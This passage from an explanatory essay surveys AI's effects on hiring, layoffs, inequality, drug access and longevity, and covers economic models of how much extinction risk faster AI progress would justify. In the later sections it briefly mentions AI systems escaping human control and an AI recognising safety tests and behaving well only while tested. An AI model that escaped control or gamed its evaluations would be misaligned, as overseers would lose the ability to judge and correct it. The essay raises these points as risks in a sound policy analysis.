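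Eurofound, an EU agency, looked at all 27 member countries and reached a different conclusion. It found that hiring had slowed by similar proportions since 2022 for people under 30 and those aged 30 to 49. Eurofound sorted occupations by how much workers actually use AI, while the ifo Institute sorted them by how much AI could in theory do. A job can score high on ifo's measure and low on Eurofound's if employers have been slow to adopt AI.

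Hiring has slowed for young people in Canada too, but not especially in jobs exposed to AI. In jobs with little exposure, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% in the six months before ChatGPT to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026, according to a Statistics Canada study reported in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. In the jobs that AI seemed most likely to take over, it fell from 3.2% to 3%. The rate for coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for earlier overhiring.

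Studies also count different things. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with graduates in the four previous summers. They found no significant rise in unemployment, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. That does not contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a café is not counted as unemployed, even though there is one fewer young programmer.

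Studies of workers of all ages tend to find even less effect. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a study by Yale and Brookings researchers, who looked for a shift in the American workforce away from the occupations at greatest risk and found broad stability. Yale's latest analysis, in October 2026, again found no clear effect, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a steep fall in their hiring would hardly change the national mix of occupations.

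TRT Haber's *Yapay zekadan etkilenen mesleklerde istihdam artışı erkeklerde, kadınlara göre daha yüksek* reports that the Pew Research Center found men's employment grew about 24% more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, while women's grew at similar rates in both. Pew compared 2017–2019 with January 2023 to June 2026, so its figures include the pandemic boom in office work, most of which came before ChatGPT.

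AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some kinds of office work, though nobody yet knows by how much. The payroll gap has kept widening, and it is largest where people use AI to replace work. Both facts are easier to explain by AI than by interest rates.

### Unemployment and layoffs

American unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026 from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but have added an average of 70,000 a month this year, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment is low partly because the workforce is shrinking. In November, 178,000 people stopped working or looking for work. With more people retiring and fewer immigrants arriving, economists think the country needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, down from more than 150,000 in 2024,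 according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The article also describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

Few people are losing their jobs. In the last week of November, 181,000 Americans filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits, the lowest number since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The holiday that week lowered the number a little, but claims have been falling all year.

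Companies nevertheless blame AI for a growing share of the job cuts they announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of them, about a fifth, and for 28% of those announced in November, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). Previously, most of the companies that blamed AI were in technology, but in November Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate also linked large cuts to it.

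Those 142,393 cuts in eleven months are fewer than the new benefit claims in that one very quiet week. The count covers plans, which companies may carry out over several years or not at all, and it includes their explanations unchecked. A chief executive might rather tell investors that the company is adopting AI than admit that sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which compiles the count, and the data company Lightcast want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That would make the claim much easier to check.

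Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 American job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). The same article describes an OECD survey in which employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. Growing firms may be quicker to buy new tools, so the survey does not show that AI creates jobs. Among employers who had cut jobs because of AI, nearly half said younger workers had suffered more, and 9% said older ones had.

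### Mass loss of paid work

In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he repeated the forecast in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Measured job losses so far are not close to that, although the five years end in 2030. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more people by now than it has.

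Amodei accepts that people found new work after earlier inventions. He thinks AI is different because it is improving faster than people can retrain and because it affects many kinds of thinking work at once. He also expects it to affect less able workers before more able ones in each field, which would leave some people with no field to move into. When a model does part of a job badly, its developers can often fix that in the next version.

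Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it would make sense to use AI where its lead was greatest and leave the rest to people, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary. Amodei answers that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the small cost of handing work to a person and checking it could exceed what the work was worth. People might still find work, but at very low pay.

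Jones is more hopeful about the next few years because of weak links. People would still do the tasks that machines could not, and their wages could stay high as long as the work depended on them. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) gives the example of radiologists, who are still well paid although AI has been reading scans for years. He adds that this may last only "for a while". He and Amodei disagree mainly about how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks.

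### Concentrated power

Amodei also worries about what would happen to democracy if the economy no longer needed most people. Workers can strike, and governments depend on their taxes, so rulers have practical reasons to listen to them. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have fewer reasons to listen. He compares the fortunes AI might create with John D. Rockefeller's, which peaked at about 2% of American GDP, and notes that the richest person alive has already passed that share.

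Armies and police forces also need people. A dictator who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on them to obey, and sometimes they refuse. Amodei fears that autonomous weapons and AI that can read everyone's messages would remove this limit. Even an elected government could use these technologies to make sure it never lost another election.

No country has yet lost its democracy in this way, and oil-rich states are an imperfect guide to whether one would. Many of them are autocracies that do not rely on taxing their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. That suggests strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

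### Several challenges at once

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that we should worry about such problems in combination as well as separately. They think AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, in many fields besides medicine. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first Moon landing would come about four and a half years after the start. The gap between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would shrink from six and a half years to about eight months.

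Their list of challenges includes AI systems that escape human control, new weapons of mass destruction, seizures of power, and AI-generated persuasion that makes it hard to know what is true. It also includes questions that few governments have started to consider, such as whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration and who may claim resources in space. Each would normally take years of debate.

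Technology would advance faster in this scenario, but people would still make many decisions at today's speed. A president's four-year term would contain forty years' worth of change. The FDA took twelve years to accept bone density as a measure in osteoporosis trials, and at that pace the same delay would span 120 years' worth of change. Politicians would also have to deal with all the problems at once. A government trying to support millions of unemployed people would have less time and money for controls on new weapons, and angry voters might be more willing to back someone who promised to fix everything by taking emergency powers.

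AI could also help governments by drafting laws, testing policies in simulations, and giving every minister the advice of thousands of experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree, and think some problems can wait until better AI is available to help solve them. But they argue that other problems will arise before then, or will be much harder to fix later. For example, a country cannot easily limit the power of a company or a general who already controls the strongest AI systems.

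Their argument depends on the century-in-a-decade forecast, which is doubtful. Slow clinical trials and the shortage of capable robots would delay many of the new technologies, and a problem that took thirty years to develop would be more like those that governments already face. Even if change came at only twice the usual pace, some governments would fall behind. In 2023 millions of people in France joined strikes and protests when the government raised the minimum pension age from 62 to 64 in response to changes in life expectancy that had taken decades.

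### Why the harms could arrive first

Jones thinks weak links may not slow AI's harms as much as its benefits, because the harms may not depend on automating every task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that damage to a single link can be enough to cause a disaster.

Suppose a factory's production involves ten tasks, each of which can handle 100 units a day. If AI doubles the capacity of nine of them, the factory still makes 100 units, because the tenth can still handle only 100. But if an attacker cuts one task to 10 units, output falls to 10, even though the other nine still work. In 2021, carmakers with nearly everything they needed stopped assembly lines because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each.

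Jones gives the examples of a person using AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An AI that could program but not do plumbing or run a kindergarten might add little to economic growth and still cause enormous damage. But defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does, and Jones says only that weak links may speed up the risks.

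### Misuse of biological knowledge

The knowledge that leads to cures can also help someone who wants to do harm. Researchers can use their understanding of how a virus infects people to make a vaccine, but a few could use it to make the virus more dangerous. Amodei ranks biology among his greatest worries because an attack could spread far beyond its first victims and would be hard to defend against.

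Until now, he argues, the people with the skill to make a biological weapon have rarely wanted to use one. Skilled biologists usually have careers and families, while most people who want to kill at random lack the training and patience. An AI that could guide an untrained person through each step would let people who want such a weapon make one without that skill. He wrote that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested its models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

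A trial in a real laboratory found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

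The result is reassuring about AI models as of mid-2025, when the hands-on work seems to have been a bigger obstacle than written instructions. It is weaker evidence about later models, because AI has improved a great deal in the year and a half since. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. It also tested beginners, so it cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills.

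### Disruption from longer lives

Even if nobody misused AI, the medical gains would disrupt arrangements that assume people die at about the age they do now, such as pensions. Suppose a pension scheme promises a 65-year-old woman $20,000 a year and expects her to live to 85. If its investments earn 3% a year, it needs about $298,000 today. If new drugs let her live to 95, it needs about $392,000, nearly a third more. The scheme would have to find the extra money for millions of people whose contributions had been set for shorter lives.

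If people lived to 150, as Amodei thinks possible, someone who worked from 20 to 65 would then be retired for 85 years. To keep today's balance between work and retirement, people would have to work until about 110. That might be reasonable for someone who was as healthy at 100 as people now are at 50, but there might not be paid work for them if the forecasts of mass unemployment are right. If AI made the economy grow as fast as optimists expect, governments could afford much longer retirements, provided they taxed enough of the gains.

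Longer careers could also block younger people. A professor who stayed in her post until 110 would hold it for perhaps 75 years, and a dictator in good health might rule for as long. Some evidence from science suggests that leading figures hold newcomers back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that after an eminent life scientist died prematurely, researchers who had never worked with that person published about 8% more in the field. Fixed terms and compulsory retirement could help, though a law that forced healthy people out of work at 70 would seem harsher if they had 80 years left to live.

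Families would change too. If a woman had a child at 30 and lived to 150, the child would inherit the family house at 120. A marriage at 30 could last 120 years. Five or six generations might be alive together, and the youngest adults would be a small minority of voters. These changes would build up over decades even if the drugs arrived within ten years, because today's adults would take decades to reach such ages. Pension schemes would be affected much earlier, because they have to set money aside as soon as forecasts of life expectancy rise.

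### Loss of purpose

Amodei thinks people could have good lives without paid work, because they do not need to be the best in the world at something to find it meaningful. They can find purpose in projects and relationships they love. But he says societies would have to stop tying people's sense of worth to the economic value they produce, and might manage the change badly.

Jones points out that people have always chosen to work less as they got richer, and counts this as a benefit. He notes that many people look forward to retirement, and he expects people to keep valuing music, sport and art made by other people. Retired people, though, have usually chosen to stop working after a career, and most of their friends have stopped too.

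People who lose work against their will often do much worse. When the textile factory that employed most of the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied how people spent their time. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library. Some of their apathy must have come from poverty, which a rich society could prevent. Losing a daily routine and the company of other workers may also have mattered, and those are harder to replace with money.

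No one has been able to study a whole society that was rich and had little need of work. Most of the young people in the payroll data have found other jobs, which some may prefer, so they don't show what such a society would be like. If AI did take most entry-level work, many people would reach their thirties without having had a career, with little precedent for what they might do instead.

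## Who would get the medicines and the goods?

People who lose work to AI would be partly compensated if the new drugs and cheaper goods reached them. Amodei is fairly confident that the drugs would spread. He thinks medicines are slow to develop but, unlike many other technologies, usually come into wide use once they exist. He guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Experience since the 1990s suggests that good drugs tend to spread, but often much more slowly than that.

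### HIV drugs in Africa

From 1996, combinations of three antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, made a fatal infection manageable in rich countries. They cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year in the West, according to Quartz. By 2003 poor countries could buy them for a dollar a day or less. But when WHO (2003) declared a global health emergency, it reported that only 50,000 of the 4.1 million people who needed the drugs in sub-Saharan Africa were getting them.

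*A Dollar A Day*, a study of the market for these drugs, attributes the first big fall in price to activists, who persuaded companies to supply pilot projects for about $1,000 a year. Generic manufacturers then drove the price down further. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's treatment for $350 to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières and for $600 to governments, according to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001). The patent holders tried to block the sale. By 2005 the price was $140, and by 2018 it was under $100 for most combinations in sub-Saharan Africa, according to UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021).

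Cheap HIV drugs still needed someone to buy them and clinics to hand them out. The number of people on treatment in sub-Saharan Africa rose to 2.25 million after the United States started a five-year, $15 billion programme and other donors joined in, according to Discover's *An AIDS Milestone, Two Years Late*. Access also depended on patients' own governments. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* cites an estimate that more than 330,000 people died because South Africa did not start a timely treatment programme between 2000 and 2005.

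Half of all people with HIV were not on treatment until 2016, twenty years after the drug combinations came into use. That overstates the delay somewhat, because until 2015 doctors in many countries waited to start treatment until a patient's immune system had weakened. Today 78% of the 40.9 million people with HIV are on treatment, and yearly deaths fell from 1.3 million in 2010 to 570,000 in 2025, according to Global Issues' *'Perilous moment' threatens to reverse years of gains in HIV/AIDS response* (2026).

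Newer HIV drugs have also reached Africa late. Appiedu-Addo, Appeaning and colleagues (2025) report in *The urgent need for newer drugs in routine HIV treatment in Africa* that US regulators approved dolutegravir in 2013, but most African countries did not add it to their programmes until 2019. They count 35 HIV products approved between 2010 and 2024, of which Ghana uses three. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since their list includes only ten new compounds from those years and no country needs them all.

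Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, gives almost complete protection against HIV infection. About 20 million people need preventive drugs of this kind, but the main international programme is reaching only a few thousand with lenacapavir and aims to reach 3 million by 2028, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). Brazil took part in the trials, but the manufacturer, Gilead, has not licensed cheap copies for sale there. International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, to $7.3 billion, so some people who already have treatment could lose it.

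### A cheap cure that most patients have not had

Hepatitis C is a harder case for Amodei, because the price problem is largely solved. The virus slowly destroys the liver. Pills that cure more than 95% of patients in 12 weeks went on sale in the United States in 2013 for about $84,000 a course. The following year, Gilead licensed Indian companies to make copies for 91 poorer countries. A course now costs as little as $57, according to the *Hepatitis C Treatment Market Memo* (2026) from the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), which helps governments negotiate drug prices.

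Even so, only 20% of the people eligible for the cure since 2015 have had it. In 2024 the disease killed about 240,000 people, and 11 million who knew they were infected had not been treated, according to WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026*. At $60 per person, drugs for those 11 million would cost about $660 million, though treating patients in rich countries would cost more.

Egypt showed that a determined government can get a new medicine to millions of people. It had one of the worst hepatitis C epidemics in the world, partly because health workers had reused needles in earlier campaigns against another disease. *Screening and Treatment Program to Eliminate Hepatitis C in Egypt* (Waked, Esmat and colleagues, 2020) reports that locally made copies of the drugs cut the price of a course of treatment from $1,650 in 2015 to $85 in 2018. The government then offered every adult a finger-prick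 test and sent teams to mosques, football stadiums and railway stations. In seven months 49.6 million people took part, and finding and curing each patient cost about $131. Egypt has now treated more than 4 million people and cut the infection rate to 0.4%, according to The New York Times' *Egypt Wiped Out Hepatitis C*.

At Egypt's cost per patient, curing all 47 million people with hepatitis C would take about $6 billion, less than donors spent on HIV in 2025. The actual cost would be higher because most countries would have to test several times as many people to find each patient. About 3.5% of the Egyptians tested had an active infection, compared with 0.6% of people worldwide.

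Most other governments have not tried. In 2023 two generic manufacturers agreed to sell the cure to any poorer country for $60 a course, and a charity, the Hepatitis Fund, promised to order 16,000 courses. The order was worth less than $1 million, but the charity could not raise the money, and by late 2024 both manufacturers had pulled out. CHAI blames small, scattered orders and a lack of funding. The infection also causes few symptoms for decades, so patients rarely demand treatment the way people with HIV did.

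### Vaccines and weight-loss drugs

Supply was the first obstacle to getting COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries. Rich countries had ordered most of the early doses before regulators cleared them, and in spring 2021 India, a main supplier to poorer countries, held back exports to deal with its own outbreak. A year after the first vaccinations, roughly three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest. Doses later became plentiful, but by then many people felt less need for vaccination, and clinics in the poorest countries struggled to deliver the doses.

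The new weight-loss drugs have been scarce and expensive even in rich countries. Wegovy, a weekly injection of the drug semaglutide, won American approval in June 2021 at a list price of about $1,350 a month, and its maker could not keep up with demand until early 2025. The World Health Organization projected in December 2025 that fewer than one in ten people who could benefit from such drugs would be getting them by 2030. Patents largely determine when cheap copies can go on sale. The main patent on semaglutide expired in India and China in March 2026, but the American patent lasts into the early 2030s.

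Faster research would not necessarily make cheap copies of a drug available sooner. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the date a company applies for it, which is normally before trials start. If AI cut five years from the trials, patients who could pay would get the drug five years sooner, while copies might arrive at about the same time as before. Licences like the one for hepatitis C can remove that wait, but the patent holder has to agree to them or a government has to impose them.

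AI could shorten other delays. Amodei expects it to improve the planning of health campaigns and to produce treatments that are easier to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that works after one dose. Such a vaccine would help a great deal where nurses are scarce. But somebody would still have to pay for it, and even $60 for hepatitis C treatment can be too much when no one has budgeted for it.

About half of Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so losing a job can also mean losing access to medicines. A translator replaced by AI could lose her insurance just as AI produced a drug she needed.

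### Who buys new products

High earners and younger shoppers account for a disproportionate share of spending on new products in American supermarkets. This is partly because new products usually start out expensive, and partly because companies design products for people with money to spend.

Early buyers of a new product can help everyone else, because they cover much of the cost of development and firms learn to make the product more cheaply as they sell more of it. The first handheld mobile phone cost $3,995 when it went on sale in the United States in the early 1980s. Today most people own a phone, and Amodei notes that rich people's phones are not much better than anyone else's. Mobile phones also spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities, although average output per person there is only about $2,000 a year.

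Phones became cheap because factories could make huge numbers of them with less and less labour. Home care and flats in crowded cities may never become cheap in the same way, and poorer households spend much of their income on rent.

Cheaper goods also help people only in proportion to what they can spend. If AI halves the price of things that make up a third of a family's budget, the family can buy everything it bought before for five-sixths of the money, which is like a 20% pay rise. If AI also cuts the family's pay by 17%, that cancels the gain, and a family with no income gains nothing.

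### Wages when machines do most of the work

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in rich countries has moved between 20% and 40%. They argue that it has stayed in that range because machines have needed people. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners buy more equipment, each extra piece earns less and workers become more valuable.

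Economists often describe this with the formula

output = (⅓*K*^*r* + ⅔*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

*K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Both equal 1 today, which gives workers two-thirds of income. This time σ measures how easily capital can replace labour. The table shows what happens if capital grows tenfold and the number of workers stays the same.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 | Machines can fully replace workers (σ infinite) |
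|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.4 times | 3.0 times | 4 times |
| Average wage | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | No change |
| Total income from capital | 0.2 times | 5.4 times | 10 times |
| Labour share | 95% | 39% | 17% |

The first column is closest to the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect AI and robots to move the economy towards the last column, where owners can keep adding machines that do not need workers and labour's share of income eventually falls to almost nothing.

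Pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. In the middle column, workers get a smaller share of a much larger total and end up 72% better off. In the last column, pay stays flat while output quadruples. Pay there would fall if machines that did the same work became cheaper, because no employer would pay a person more than the machine cost.

Jones and Tonetti expect some essential tasks to still need people for decades. If so, the labour share could even rise. Trammell and Patel accept this, and their forecast is about what would happen after that stage.

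### Why existing wealth would matter more

If most income came from capital, it would go to the people who already own capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares traded on the stock market. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

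About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house would earn its owner little from automation, whereas a stake in a robotics company might earn a great deal.

Today someone without wealth can catch up by working, and a poor country can catch up by importing machines for workers who have few. Trammell and Patel think full automation would largely remove both ways of catching up. Inheritance would then matter more, especially if the rich kept earning higher returns. If a large fortune earned 12% a year and small savings earned 10%, the ratio between them would double in about 40 years. Wealthy investors already have better access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

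Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality in check, although owners can make new investments in countries that don't charge it. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that their case mixes several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Owners have to spend part of their income on replacing old machines, so if robots became obsolete every three years, their owners would be less rich than capital's share of income suggested.

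### Could abundance make up for inequality?

People with a small share of a very large economy could still live well. If the poorer half of a country went from receiving 20% of its income to 5% while total income grew tenfold, that half would still receive two and a half times as much as before. Amodei is fairly hopeful about access within rich countries, because markets usually make valuable technologies cheaper and voters would demand treatments that greatly improved their lives.

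This argument assumes that everyone keeps some income, whether from wages, savings or government payments, which growth alone does not guarantee. In the example, if the poorer half's share fell to 1%, they would have half as much as they do now, however many new products were in the shops. The argument also assumes that the things people depend on become cheap. Rich buyers could bid up land in popular cities, though Trammell and Patel expect them to take little interest in ordinary houses, which would be bad for their owners and good for tenants.

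The pessimistic case requires more technical progress. Machines would have to do nearly all work, including care and repairs, before labour's share of income fell close to zero. It also assumes that governments let wealth concentrate. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in a democracy, because the state would no longer have to worry that high taxes discourage work. However, people in poor countries could not vote for a share of American or Chinese wealth, and would depend on foreign governments and donors, as many HIV programmes do now.

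## How much risk would faster medical progress justify?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. But many researchers think the same AI might kill everyone, so several people have tried to calculate how much of that risk would be worth taking.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make this danger widely known with *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also stresses the danger of waiting. Others have compared building such AI to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, because everyone alive today will die within decades if medicine stays roughly as it is.

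Bostrom bases his calculations on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, human extinction is as bad as the early deaths of the roughly eight billion people now alive, and the loss of everyone who might have lived later doesn't count.

### The 97% rule

Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone's risk at that level for good, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

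Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, *x* would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general rule also allows for life getting better:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

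Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If life became twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

The rule shows only when launching would raise average life expectancy. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so the 97% figure is not a recommendation.

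In November 2026 Bostrom called 1,200 to 1,400 years "a quite conservative lower bound", according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. The figure is conservative in assuming that accidents and infections would stay as common as they are for young adults now, but it also assumes that treatment could keep a person's death rate at its youthful level, which nobody has shown. But the possible gain is so large that even a small chance of it greatly raises the average. If success had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gave them 60, the average would be 194 years and the limit on justified risk would be 79%.

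### How long to wait for safer AI

Developers could also launch later, after more research had made the AI safer. Suppose the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, and each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. Waiting one year cuts the launch risk to 47.5%, which raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. People who die during that year miss the long life a successful launch would have given them, but an immediate launch would have succeeded only half the time. Waiting therefore lowers each person's chance of a long life by 1.25 points through earlier death, which is less than the 2.5 points gained from a safer launch, so it is better to wait.

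The gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls, and the loss grows. They balance when the risk equals

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, here about 0.051 a year. This gives 32%, which the risk would reach after about nine years.

An early launch is best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If the risk fell by only 1% of its level each year, waiting would reduce it too little to be worthwhile, and it would be best to launch at once with a 50% risk. If the risk halved every year, four years would be enough to bring it down to about 3%.

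Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table gives the results of his formulas when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every future year counts equally | 9 years | 32% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 15 years | 23% |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
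| The same, and people are somewhat averse to risk | 9 years | 32% |

Discounting the future makes people more willing to wait for transformative AI, because most of the benefit lies centuries away. They are less willing to wait if life would be better after the launch, since each year of delay is a year without that improvement.

These waits are probably too short, because the model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying every year. That produces the right average of 40 remaining years but puts too many of the deaths early on. In reality about 0.75% of people die each year, and at that rate the formula gives a wait of 29 years and a final risk of about 12%. People now alive would die at a higher rate as they waited and grew older, so the best wait is between nine and 29 years.

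### Quick development, then a pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before developers can build superintelligence from the time between building and launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them, and to slow as the easier problems run out. In most of his scenarios, the best pause between building and launch lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up the earlier work can even be worthwhile, because the period of fast safety research then starts sooner.

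Safety tests would help decide how long the pause should be. Bostrom supposes that the risk of disaster is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. He assumes that a system with, say, a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. A single pass would then lower the average estimate to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%. Developers who followed the results would launch early if the system kept passing and hold back if it kept failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to stop, and if the AI cannot recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

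Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Its weak point is the assumption that someone could stop at the right moment. He thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, but says any lead is now a matter of months.

Bostrom also lists ways a government ban could backfire. If it exempted the armed forces, research might move from civilian companies to weapons programmes with less public scrutiny. If only some countries joined, the work would continue in the others. A ban that every country enforced might never end. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they would also apply to the pause he wants.

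### Who gains most from speed

People who are old or sick have the most to lose from waiting. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by a twentieth each year, a person with ten years left would accept a launch once the risk was below 66%, while a person with 60 years left would wait until it was below 23%.

Even the second figure is too high for many young people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes everyone would have after success. New treatments would do little to lengthen that person's life until they were much older, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting many years for safer AI.

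Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose if things go wrong and more to gain if they go well. He argues that if governments give extra weight to the worst off, they should prefer an earlier launch. But this assumes that the new treatments would reach poor people. If cures for ageing spread as slowly as the cure for hepatitis C has, many poor people would bear the risk and die before they benefited.

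Bostrom rejects the view that a person who has lived to 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would favour a later launch, because an earlier one would put young people's normal lifespans at risk. He argues that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

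### Would higher incomes be worth the risk?

Economists have asked the same question with income as the main benefit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with a model in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. A year of life is worth about six years' consumption today, so the risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption a year. That is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises with income, and people should stop using the AI when that value reaches ten.

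How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the logarithmic case, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total chance of extinction of about one in three. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and brings a 4% chance. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the cost would be 12%, and people should not use the AI at all.

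Jones's other model has a one-time risk of extinction at the start and lets AI lengthen lives. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
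| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has an upper limit however much a person consumes, so even infinite consumption would justify only a small risk. The value of living longer has no such limit. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being in the same units, since both change a person's chance of being alive. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy, which would justify a 50% risk under Bostrom's simple rule. Jones's figures are lower mainly because he discounts future years.

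Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much less tolerance for risk. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, discount the future at 3%, and leave out any increase in lifespan. With their preferred value of 1.5 for γ (which they call θ), the largest acceptable risk is 0.28%. It is about 45% if γ is 1, and about 0.001% if γ is 2. If AI were certain to cause extinction, it would be worth having only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

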